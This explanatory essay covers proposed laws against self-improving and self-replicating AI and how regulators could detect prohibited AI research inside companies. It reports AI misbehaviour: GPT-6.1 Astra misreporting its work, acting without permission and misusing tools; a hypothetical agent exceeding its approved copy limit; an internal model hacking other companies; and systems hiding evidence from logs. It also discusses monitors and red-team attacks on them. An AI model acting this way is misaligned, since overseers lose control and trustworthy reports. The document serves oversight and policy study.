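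### OpenAI's safety cases and the GPT-6.1 Astra decision

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI adopted a weaker form of the bounds requirement for its own research. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings complexity that aviation and nuclear power don't face.

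The proposal applies during training, when a model can already do harm. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how the process would work:

1. The training team writes a case that covers the model's alignment, its confinement and the monitoring of its behaviour.
2. Another employee writes a "dissent report" that looks for gaps and gives an independent estimate of the risk, and the team must respond.
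3. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Any one of them can veto the run.
4. The run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. If a new security flaw or other discovery might invalidate the case, the company starts its plan for pausing all affected runs.

The dissent report addresses a known weakness of safety cases. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. The official review found that the people responsible for its safety case had already assumed the aircraft was safe. An employee whose job is to find faults makes that mistake less likely, though the critic, the people who write the safety case and the people with a veto would all work for OpenAI.

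In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz thinks the plan would be far better than current practice if OpenAI carried it out fully. But he doubts that it would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI, and he worries about relying on lists of known risks. He would also count an attempt at misconduct as an incident even if the safeguards stopped it. That would be a sensible addition, because a blocked escape attempt undermines any argument that the model wouldn't try to escape.

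The same day, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was better at finishing difficult tasks but less honest about what it had done, and it sometimes continued without asking the user's permission. It also used outside tools when that could be unsafe, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to balance persistence against staying within "scope authorization", meaning what the user has allowed.

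Anyone who sells agents faces a conflict between making them persistent and keeping them within limits. If a download fails, a customer may be pleased that the agent finds another source, but not if it uses a colleague's password to do so. Training an agent to get past obstacles can make it less likely to obey limits, because it may treat a limit as another obstacle.

The decision shows that a company can hold back a profitable model because it doesn't stay within bounds, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI had demonstrated bounds for the models it released. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.1 did worse on alignment tests than GPT-6 Astra, which remained on sale despite the British institute's findings. OpenAI mainly found that the new model was worse than the old one, whereas a regulator applying ControlAI's rule would have asked whether either model had a robust safety case.

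The delay was also short. OpenAI resumed the training it had paused in September and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The next day, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before it moved from internal use to customers.

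### Whether the rule would ban every general-purpose model

The obvious objection to the bounds requirement is that no general-purpose model could meet it. If "robust" means anything like proof, the objection is largely right about frontier agents. Their developers can't show that the agents are unable to exceed the bounds, their safeguards have failed in practice, and tests of whether they behave well have given conflicting results.

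It isn't true of every general-purpose model, though. METR's sample policy relies partly on evidence that a model is weaker overall than the best models of early 2024 and scores well below them on dangerous skills. Millions of people used those models without a catastrophe, which is reasonable evidence that a weaker model won't cause one. A small model that drafts letters could probably pass, and so could many products with limited access.

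Supporters of the ban can reply that it is meant to stop systems nobody can bound. A company that couldn't say how much weight its bridge would hold wouldn't be allowed to open it just because other bridges are useful. OpenAI has accepted part of this reasoning. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, it argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It also wants developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Altman would let the limits rise as confidence in safety grows.

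But ControlAI's own plans don't fit a ban on every powerful general-purpose model. Its brief proposes licences for training frontier models and building products on them, which would make little sense if the bounds rule forbade all those models. Leahy and Alfour also write in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* that ControlAI thinks the risk of extinction is concentrated in superintelligent systems. If so, a rule that removed today's coding assistants would sacrifice a great deal and prevent relatively little of the harm ControlAI most fears, unless those assistants were helping to build superintelligence.

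A legislature could resolve this by making the required evidence depend on both the model's abilities and its access. For a weak model, the developer would need only a short argument that it lacks dangerous abilities. A frontier coding agent could work in a confined domain if outsiders had tried and failed to break the confinement, but good test scores alone wouldn't qualify it for open internet access. The developer could apply for a wider domain when it had better evidence. This would keep many useful products available, though with less of the independence that customers now pay for. For a system capable enough to defeat any confinement its developer could build, the rule would amount to a ban until someone found a better argument for its safety than its results on the developer's tests.

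## Rules on capabilities, on behaviour and on activities

Legislators can write a ban as one of three kinds of rule, which differ in what a prosecutor must prove. A capability rule prohibits a system because of what it can do, a behaviour rule applies when the system does something, and an activity rule restricts what its developer does. Ordinary law has all three. American law restricts owning a machine gun even if the owner never fires it, many countries make owners pay when their dogs bite someone, and driving without a licence is an offence even for a good driver.

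The table gives a sample clause of each kind.

| | Self-improvement | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Capability rule | Nobody may develop or run an AI system that can train a more capable successor without human help. | Nobody may develop or run an AI system that can install a working copy of itself on a computer it has no permission to use. |
| Behaviour rule | If an AI system trains a model, or changes the code for a training run, without a named person's approval, its operator commits an offence. | If an AI system runs more copies of itself than a named person has approved, or runs them anywhere else, its operator commits an offence. |
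| Activity rule | No developer may let an AI system edit the training code of a frontier model without a permit and a log of every edit. | No developer may give an AI system access to its own weights, or the power to start new instances, without a permit and a fixed limit. |

A capability rule can stop a dangerous system before anyone uses it. But it depends on tests, and a developer who expects a bad result has a reason to test carelessly or not at all. It can also suddenly make a lawful model illegal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on real software problems tripled when researchers moved it to the scaffold that the Darwin Gödel Machine had developed. If an outsider published a scaffold like that, every company running the model might be breaking the law without having changed anything.

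A behaviour rule, such as a ban on an agent starting more than ten copies of itself, is easier to state than a capability rule because it specifies a definite act. But it applies only after the act, and a fine can't recover model weights that have reached a hacked server. A court also can't fine or imprison software, so the law has to make a person or company responsible. The rule then works mainly by giving them a reason to prevent the act.

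An activity rule binds people from the start and leaves records, such as permits, job tickets and lists of who gave an agent access to what. Its main weakness is that a company barred from automating AI research could relabel the same work as software maintenance or alignment. Strict wording, on the other hand, makes the rule too broad. The sample clause would require a permit for an agent that corrects a spelling mistake in the training code.

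### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Its permanent ban is a capability rule, but the sponsors described the forbidden capabilities in three different ways that month:

- The announcement, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, covered systems that surpass human intelligence, could overthrow governments, or have "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands".
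- The summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities matching or exceeding people's across "a broad range of domains or tasks". It also covered systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".
- The sponsors' release on introduction, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, required a system to exceed people "across most domains", or to be able to destroy or disempower humanity.

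These differences could decide whether a model is covered. A model that matches people at programming, mathematics, translation and legal research might already meet the summary's wording, since four fields are arguably a "broad range". Under the later wording, it would have to be better than people in most fields, and someone would have to list the fields. None of the three versions specifies whether to compare the model with an average person or the best expert.

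The phrase "can easily be modified" closes an obvious gap, because otherwise a developer could build a system that gains a forbidden ability as soon as someone adds a scaffold. The release on introduction omits the phrase. Under the announcement, the ability to subvert a shutdown command was enough to make a system illegal, but the other two versions treat it as a fault that developers would remove under the supervision of a new federal agency. That is more sensible, because any good coding agent can write a script that restarts a program, which is arguably the same ability.

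Nobody can test directly whether a system could disempower humanity. Testers can measure some of the skills this would take, such as hacking or persuasion, but someone would still have to judge what level of each is enough.

Self-improvement isn't in any of these definitions. When the bill was introduced, Casar said it would immediately halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". He was presumably referring to its temporary pause on advanced AI development. The pause is a rule on activity, because a company would break it by continuing the work, whatever its models could do. It would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment. The sponsors' summaries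 don't specify how capable a model must be to count as "advanced", and they don't mention replication.

The penalties apply to attempts as well as violations. An individual could receive up to 20 years in prison. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which means forced dissolution and the loss of its charter, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

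### Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act

Representative Ro Khanna announced his bill on 28 September in a summary he gave to CNBC. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, reports that the bill would prohibit recursive self-improvement by AI models, as well as models that alter their core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. The ban would last until the government had set up safeguards and a new agency had approved the activity.

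On that account the ban is a behaviour rule, since it covers models that do these things. Common Dreams describes a ban on AI that is "capable of" improving itself and modifying its objectives without human input, which would be a capability rule. In IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*, Khanna defines recursive self-improving AI as "AI that can train itself" and says that nobody can build it yet, which doesn't settle whether the ban covers behaviour or capability. If the final text follows the capability wording, owning such a model would be illegal, whereas the behaviour wording would let a company own one as long as it never let the model train itself.

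Some of the listed changes are also easier to prove than others. Containment and shutdown controls are ordinary software, so an investigator can compare the code before and after. But a model's "core objectives" aren't written down in its weights. Any update to the weights might alter them slightly, and researchers have no reliable way to tell whether it did.

The rest of the bill mostly regulates activities. Developers would need licences to train and deploy models, and independent auditors inside each frontier company would report to the agency. Employees would face criminal penalties if they disabled safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems, or knowingly deployed an unauthorised system. The summary doesn't list replication as an offence, but it does include controls to stop models escaping from a company's computers, which would cover the most dangerous kind of copying.

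### Disclosure and risk management instead of a ban

Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan, a Democrat and a Republican, introduced a bill in August that would prohibit none of this. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026) concerns the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers. NIST would have to track trends in what AI can do, including how far it can do AI research autonomously. It could sign an agreement to test a frontier model before deployment only if two conditions were met:

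- The developer agrees to disclose, on request, how far AI helped to build the model. This could include an estimate of how much of that work no person reviewed, and the method behind the estimate.
- The tests cover the model's own ability to do AI research.

The bill therefore calls for measuring both a capability and an activity, and the figures would help anyone who later had to draft a ban. In his office's press release, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Rep. George Whitesides says that Washington is "essentially flying blind" on how fast companies are handing AI development to machines.

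But a developer that doesn't want to disclose anything can decline to sign. NIST would then be barred from testing its model under an agreement, so the government could know less about that company than it does now. A developer could also satisfy a request for existing metrics by keeping none, although NIST could still ask for an estimate.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary too, but it helps companies meet binding duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter asks developers of the most capable models to assess four kinds of large-scale risk, including the risk that people lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model. Developers should consider capabilities that include self-replication, self-improvement and the automation of AI research. They define their own levels of risk, decide in advance which levels are acceptable,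 and shouldn't proceed if a model exceeds the acceptable levels. They also report serious incidents.

The code thus makes capabilities a reason for caution without setting a point at which any of them becomes illegal. Two companies could set different limits for the same capability and both comply. This avoids a bad definition, but it largely lets companies decide where to set the limits, a decision that a ban would take away from them.

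| Proposal | Self-improvement | Replication | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar | Halted during the pause, according to Casar | Not named in the sponsors' summaries | Introduced in September; not law |
| Khanna | Banned until an agency approves it | Indirectly, through containment | Announced in September; not law |
| Whitesides–Harrigan | Disclosure and testing | Not mentioned | Introduced in August as H.R. 10180; not law |
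| EU code | Developers assess and limit the risk | Developers assess and limit the risk | In use; voluntary |

The American bills have poor prospects. Republicans control Congress, and Common Dreams reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson wants any guardrails to be voluntary. Bills that haven't passed also lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors would have to introduce them again. An older bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory federal testing of advanced AI, with fines of at least $1 million a day. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) lists no action on it since its referral to a committee on 29 September 2025. The text on Congress.wiki calls for a report to Congress on test results, including "self-replication capabilities", rather than a ban.

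### One case under three rules

Suppose an engineer tells an agent to cut the cost of training the company's next model by 20%. The agent may edit the training code, and the engineer has approved running up to ten instances of it. The agent rewrites the part of the code that selects training examples. It then starts 40 copies of itself on the company's own computers, and each copy trains a small model with a different version of the code. The agent picks the best version and writes a summary, hiding nothing. The engineer reads the summary for two minutes and approves the change. Nobody is hurt, and the new model costs 22% less to train and is slightly more capable than planned.

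The table applies the sample clauses.

| | Who is liable | From when | What a prosecutor must prove | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability rule | The company | The day it has an agent with the forbidden ability, before any assignment | That the agent could train a better successor without help, or copy itself onto other people's computers | Acquittal |
| Behaviour rule | The company, as operator | When the eleventh copy starts, and when the small models start training | What the agent did and what the engineer had approved | Conviction for the copies; uncertain for the training |
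| Activity rule | The company | When it gives the agent access, before any code changes | That the agent had access and the company had no permit | Conviction |

The charge under the capability rule fails because people chose the goal, built most of the training system and started the final run. The episode shows that the agent is a good engineer, but not that it could do the whole job. The copies inside the company's data centre also don't show that the agent could break into anyone else's. This company would be acquitted, while a company that had a far more dangerous agent but never switched it on outside a test would be guilty.

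Under the behaviour rule, the instance log proves the extra copies. The company could argue that the order to cut costs also approved the small training runs, and a court might agree. The change to the successor's code would be lawful, because a named engineer approved it. She spent only two minutes on a summary, which is a poor review, so the clause would need a test of whether she understood what she was approving.

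The activity rule produces the simplest trial, which hardly depends on the agent's conduct. The sample clause depends on which files the agent could edit, so it wouldn't help the company to say that it was doing cost engineering rather than AI research. That defence would work against a clause about "automating AI research". Tying an activity rule to access is probably the best protection against relabelling, though it covers more harmless work.

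The actual proposals would treat the company very differently. Under the Sanders–Casar pause, it couldn't develop an advanced successor, with or without the agent. Khanna's ban would probably not apply to the training, because people still directed it. It might apply to the copies if the agent had removed a software limit of ten, because that would change its own containment, but not if the limit existed only in the engineer's message. The Whitesides bill would require disclosure only if the company had signed a testing agreement and NIST asked. Under the EU code, the company would consider the episode in its next risk assessment.

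### What AI researchers think of red lines

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers about the automation of AI research in August and September 2025. They had invited 182, and these 25 agreed. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had previously worked at one, and nine were academics. The others came from other companies and nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

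But they were split on whether red lines would help, and even supporters saw problems. The study defined a red line as a limit that should trigger "a big response" from developers or governments, so some supporters may have wanted less than a ban. Almost all participants favoured making companies more transparent, for example through compulsory reports on how far they have automated their research. Five clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds.

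The most useful objection is that if legislators define a line by something measurable, such as a benchmark score, that measure can stop reflecting the danger. A line such as "autonomous self-improvement" is closer to the danger, but nobody knows how to measure it. One forecaster said that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of an intelligence explosion.

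The 2026 drafts have both problems. The copies in the invented case are easy to count, but 40 copies in a company's own data centre are hardly a threat, and a rule that only capped the number at ten would miss a single copy in the wrong place. "Disempowerment of humanity" describes what Sanders and Casar fear, but a tester cannot measure it.

Other participants worried about timing. A former researcher at a frontier company pointed out that a line set too early could hinder useful work, while one set too late would be useless. Another expected that AI might pass a fixed threshold without much happening, which would make the threshold look silly. A third called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". That is a fair argument for them, because it is harder for a company to argue its way past a crude rule than to sway an official's judgement.

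The study is better evidence of what the arguments are than of how common they are. The sample wasn't random. Ten of the 25 participants came through personal contacts and recommendations, and an AI model sorted the answers for the charts. Many participants worked for companies that a ban would restrict. The interviews took place before the Hugging Face attack and before Anthropic estimated that Claude led a quarter of its AI research, so some participants may have since changed their minds.

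### Vagueness and intent

Vague wording is a legal risk as well as a practical one. Under the US Constitution, courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids or if it invites arbitrary enforcement. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people previously convicted of crimes that posed "a serious potential risk" of injury. Judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and then guess how risky it was. A jury deciding whether a model could disempower humanity would also have to guess, because that has never happened. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* calls superintelligence a "nebulous term", and a defence lawyer could cite companies that have used it differently.

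The same vagueness does little harm in a research programme. The *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, from the Office of Rep. Brad Sherman, would fund methods for detecting and preventing "self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation, self-replication" in AI. Scientists can use a grant to work out what ambition in a machine would mean, but nobody should be imprisoned under a law that relies on the term before they have done so.

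Intent is hardest to handle in a capability rule. American law on machine guns covers weapons that can easily be restored to automatic fire, much as the Sanders–Casar summary covers systems that "can easily be modified". In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the owner of a modified rifle said he didn't know it could fire automatically. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew about the features that made it a machine gun. If courts read an AI law the same way, an executive would be guilty only if she knew what the model could do, which would give her a reason not to find out. A legislature could prevent this by making it an offence not to test.

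Knowledge is much easier to prove for an activity. Khanna's bill would require a prosecutor to show that someone knowingly deployed an unauthorised system, which means proving that the person knew there was no licence. The penalty he reportedly proposes for disabling logging needs more care. An engineer who turns off a log for ten minutes because a disk is full shouldn't face the same charge as one who does it to hide an agent's work.

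It makes sense for behaviour rules to treat a company differently from its staff. The company could pay a fine for extra copies whether or not anyone intended them, because it is best placed to prevent them. A prison sentence should require proof that a person intended the copying or knowingly ignored a serious risk of it.

### Combining the three

A law could combine the three kinds of rule, using each for what it does best. Capability tests could decide which systems need a permit. A developer whose system was misjudged would then face some paperwork instead of being shut down, so the regulator could set the threshold low and revise it every few months. The permit would regulate activities by setting what an agent may edit, how many copies it may run and where. Certain behaviour, such as exceeding those limits, would require the company to stop the agent and report what happened. The AI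 Kill Switch Act, another House bill, would similarly require developers to report incidents and preserve forensic records, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

The statute could keep a broad statement of purpose to guide the regulator, with criminal penalties only for breaking the precise rules published under it. People could go to prison for knowingly working without a permit, falsifying a test or destroying records. A jury can understand these offences without deciding what superintelligence is.

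In the invented case, the company would have needed a permit before the agent worked on the training code. The eleventh copy would have been a breach, but a minor one if the company had noticed it, stopped the agent and reported it. The engineer would have broken no criminal law. If the company had edited the log to show ten copies instead of 40, and an inspector had been able to discover this, the people responsible could have gone to prison.

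## Detecting prohibited AI development inside a company

A permit system is useful only if inspectors can tell when a company works without a permit or edits its logs. These violations are hard to detect under a ban on AI that improves AI, because almost all the evidence is on the company's own computers.

### Why outsiders see so little

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 Apollo Research report by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, predicts that companies will deploy their most advanced systems internally first and may never release some of them. A company that gains a lead by using a model for its own research has less reason to sell it. The internal version may also have different safeguards and wider permissions than the version customers use.

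Existing law may already apply to AI development inside a company. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 American and European laws and proposals, and found that "deploy" could usually be read to cover more than public release. Even where a law applies, a regulator still has to find out what the company is doing.

Testing the products a company sells doesn't reveal much about what it is developing internally. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The acceleration that METR found becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included.

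Prohibited AI development looks like ordinary software engineering. An agent that rewrites training code to make the next model more capable uses the same tools as an agent that fixes a memory error in the same file. CSET found that some experts see the use of AI in research as a warning sign, while others consider it a "mundane extension of existing software tools".

Prohibited AI development does not need one large training run that a regulator could watch for, because researchers develop new methods through many small experiments. A data centre running these experiments looks much the same from the outside as one processing customers' questions.

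### Six signals and their innocent explanations

In August 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP) published 23 recommendations by Fist, Khan and colleagues. The original report behind them lists information that would help outsiders follow automated AI research, including computing use by task, changes in research staff, and how often people review each type of work. The table includes several of these signals.

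| Signal | What it can show | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Computing use by purpose | How much goes to experiments that AI designed | The agents are testing a product for safety |
| Records of who wrote and approved code | Whether anyone had time to read a change | The change was trivial, such as a renamed file |
| Number and running time of agents | How much work continues without direction | The agents are running slow tests overnight |
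| Research output compared with staff | Whether AI is doing work that people used to do | The company hired contractors or bought more chips |
| Unexplained jumps in efficiency | Whether research has suddenly sped up | One researcher had a good idea, or a rival published one |
| Reports from staff | What the work was for and who made the decisions | The employee saw only part of an approved project |

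Computing records are a good place to start because every experiment uses chips and companies already track chip use to control costs. IFP suggests comparing the computing spent on AI-designed and human-designed experiments. If the AI-designed share rose from 20% to 70% in three months, AI would be choosing much more of the research, though people might still be approving its choices. The company also decides how to label each job, so an inspector should compare a sample of the labels with the code that ran.

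Approval records can show that a review was too quick to be serious. If five engineers approve 400 changes in an eight-hour day, they have at most six minutes for each. That may be enough time to review a renamed file but not a new training method. The record therefore needs to include each change's size and purpose as well as the approver's name.

Inspectors need a baseline to judge whether a jump in efficiency is suspicious. If software becomes 2.5 times as efficient each year, one of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected, a company needs about nine months to halve the computing required for a given result. An inspector would have reason to ask for an explanation if a company did this in six weeks. A sudden improvement doesn't prove that AI is improving itself, however, because reasoning models also brought one without such a feedback loop. The inspector could ask who had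 the idea, what they tried first and why it works. If people made the discovery, there are usually notes, records of failed attempts and someone who can answer these questions.

Staff can tell inspectors the purpose of a project, which is hard to infer from machine records. But the usefulness of their answers depends on the questions. An employee who can't reliably estimate how much AI speeds up her work may still know who chose last week's experiments and whether anyone could have refused them.

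Several signals are stronger evidence than one, but they may have the same cause. For example, a better coding model could increase the number of agents, the amount of code and the research output per person in the same month. An inspector who counted these as three independent pieces of evidence would be overconfident.

### A worked example of false alarms

A hypothetical company runs 30,000 agents, about as many as Anthropic ran at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August. Thirty of them do prohibited work. A monitor detects 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

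| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited work | 28 | 2 | 30 |
| Permitted work | 599 | 29,371 | 29,970 |
| All agents | 627 | 29,373 | 30,000 |

Fewer than 5% of the alarms are real, although the monitor is right about nearly every agent. Permitted agents outnumber the others by 999 to one, so a small error rate among them produces most of the alarms. If p is the proportion of agents doing prohibited work, c the proportion of those that the monitor catches, and f the proportion of permitted agents that it wrongly flags, the share of alarms that are real is

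c × p / (c × p + f × (1 − p))

The monitor is still useful. An agent picked at random has a one in 1,000 chance of doing prohibited work, while a flagged agent has about a one in 22 chance. A flag is therefore enough to justify looking at the agent's records, but not to justify a fine or treating the engineer who started the agent as a suspect.

A regulator can learn almost nothing from the number of alarms. A company that obeyed the law would still get about 600, and if the errors were independent, chance alone would often change that number by about 25. The guilty company's 627 would look normal. A rule that punished companies for having too many alarms would mostly punish those that were unlucky or used strict monitors.

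Catching more violations would hardly increase the share of alarms that are real. Even if the monitor caught all 30, under 5% of its alarms would be real. Reducing its false alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% would raise that share to about half. However, a stricter standard for raising an alarm usually means missing more violations, so the company may do better to add a second check of each alarm. If that check had the monitor's original error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 27 real alarms and 12 false ones would remain. A second monitor built on the same AI model would probably make many of the same mistakes and so help much less.

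Sorting the alarms by project could help even more. If the 30 agents all work on one project, an investigator could spot that project immediately. The monitor will flag about 28 of the agents, whereas a permitted project of the same size would produce fewer than one alarm on average.

If a person spent two hours on each alarm, the 627 cases would take 31 people a full working week. At Anthropic, about 50 transcripts a week reach a human reviewer, and at that rate the cases would take 12 weeks. It would be quicker to check first whether each job had a valid permit, then read the code of the jobs that didn't, and interview staff only about the cases that remained unresolved. The company would have to preserve every flagged agent's logs until someone had cleared that agent.

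### What companies report about themselves

Most public information about AI research inside companies comes from the companies. Anthropic's model documentation and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

METR's reviews show why someone outside the company should read the evidence. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and expected the company to revise the public version. When the next report came out in August, only a reader with access to both the public and private versions could notice that Anthropic was more confident in the public one. Brinsa reports that Anthropic privately thought its estimate of the speed-up was more likely too high than too low, so the difference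 didn't entirely favour the company.

The law requires companies to disclose very little of this information. According to IFP, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act make frontier companies publish safety frameworks that apply to internal models, but neither requires disclosures specific to automated research. Neither law would have forced OpenAI to disclose that an internal model had reached the internet and hacked other companies.

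Two bills in Congress would go further. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require periodic confidential reports to the Department of Commerce on catastrophic risks from internal use, and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would cover internal models that have shown "when unprompted" that they can materially accelerate AI research. Read literally, this condition could exempt a model that does AI research because an engineer told it to, which is the usual case.

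A company's report is more credible when the company is liable for false statements. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic's stock-market prospectus in October mentioned a delay of more than a month in training a new model. Because lying to investors carries legal risk, Tech Trenches accepts that some delay probably happened. But the dates came from Anthropic, and no outsider had seen the original schedule. A law on AI research could create similar liability and also require companies to file their schedules in advance.

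### Evaluators inside the companies

Since mid-October 2026, Anthropic has given six METR researchers employee-like access to its new models, according to Punto Informatico. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says this arrangement is separate from METR's eleven-week assessment of the company, ETV Bharat reports. That assessment is still the best guide to what outsiders can learn with good access. METR interviewed staff and saw measurements from several stages of training, the computing used in each area, test scores for unreleased models, and the company's own forecasts. An outsider could not have worked out most of this from products and press releases.

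The main limit was on what METR could publish, since Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. METR could say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than it should for such an important question.

Six people also can't watch 30,000 agents themselves, since each would be responsible for 5,000, so they need good monitoring software and the freedom to choose which projects to examine. Employee-like access may not give them that freedom, because ordinary employees don't see every project. The arrangement is voluntary, so the evaluators can't order Anthropic to stop a project or to continue their access.

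OpenAI's arrangement is more limited. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, giving each the access its evaluation needs. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but says the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will examine whether training rewarded models for secretly working against their developers, whether demanding tests can provoke such behaviour, whether models have tried it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. These questions don't cover whether AI is doing research that a law would forbid, so a regulator enforcing a ban would have to give evaluators that task explicitly.

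Under the publication terms at OpenAI, the company may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so. This restriction protects OpenAI from rumours, but it weakens staff reports as a source, especially where an employee is the only witness.

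Evaluators can also test the monitoring software. In March, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents. In October, METR reported that it had done a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI with an employee of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. A company that claims its monitor catches 95% of violations should therefore have to let outsiders test that claim.

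The evaluators' independence depends partly on money. METR runs on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but the companies provide access and free use of their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. A company that disliked a report could withdraw both. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that governments and industry ensure that evaluators have enough funding and access. A law guaranteeing access would give evaluators less reason to fear publishing unfavorable findings.

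The format of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* would suit checking compliance with a ban. Participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public one containing only what the companies had approved. METR designed the exercise to cover whole companies rather than individual models and to be repeated periodically. A review tied to product releases could miss months of research on a model that the company never sells.

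### Auditors, regulators and whistleblowers

An auditor checks a company's records against a written standard. For example, they could pick 200 changes to training code at random and see whether a named person with the right permit had approved each one. This requires less technical judgement than METR's work, but it depends on records that companies may not keep.

Stix and colleagues recommend measures that would create many of those records. They want companies to decide who may use an advanced internal model and for what, and to describe the model's abilities and safeguards before internal use begins. A new body would supervise decisions about internal deployment, and a separate team would help enforce the rules through technical monitoring and human review. These recommendations are addressed to companies, so a legislature would have to make the measures compulsory if it wanted auditors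 to rely on them.

Unlike an invited evaluator, a regulator can demand records, question people under oath and prosecute anyone who destroys evidence. IFP therefore thinks that enforcement within one country may be feasible today without new technology. It wants at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's centre for testing AI, and would let the centre place staff inside frontier companies. IFP had earlier recommended a staff of 184 for the centre.

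But IFP would make public disclosure compulsory only for matters such as risk management and incidents, not for companies' figures on automated research. That may be reasonable while the research is legal. Under a ban, a company breaking the law would be the least likely to volunteer its figures, so the regulator would need a right to see them, even if they weren't published.

Whistleblowers can tell a regulator where to look. SB 53 protects employees who reasonably believe that their company's activities create a catastrophic danger or break the law, and IFP says this could cover automated AI research. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would strengthen protection nationwide. A clear ban would help because an employee could point to a broken rule without judging whether a catastrophe was likely.

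Automation reduces the number of possible whistleblowers. If five people supervise AI agents doing work that once needed 200 researchers, only those five may know enough to object. Inspectors then have to rely more on logs. METR argued in October that companies should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical, because AI systems have started to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. Neither the agents nor the people being inspected should be able to change those records.

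### A draft treaty that restricts research

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). The treaty would create a coalition, led by the United States and China, to halt progress towards superintelligence until it was safe to continue, possibly for decades.

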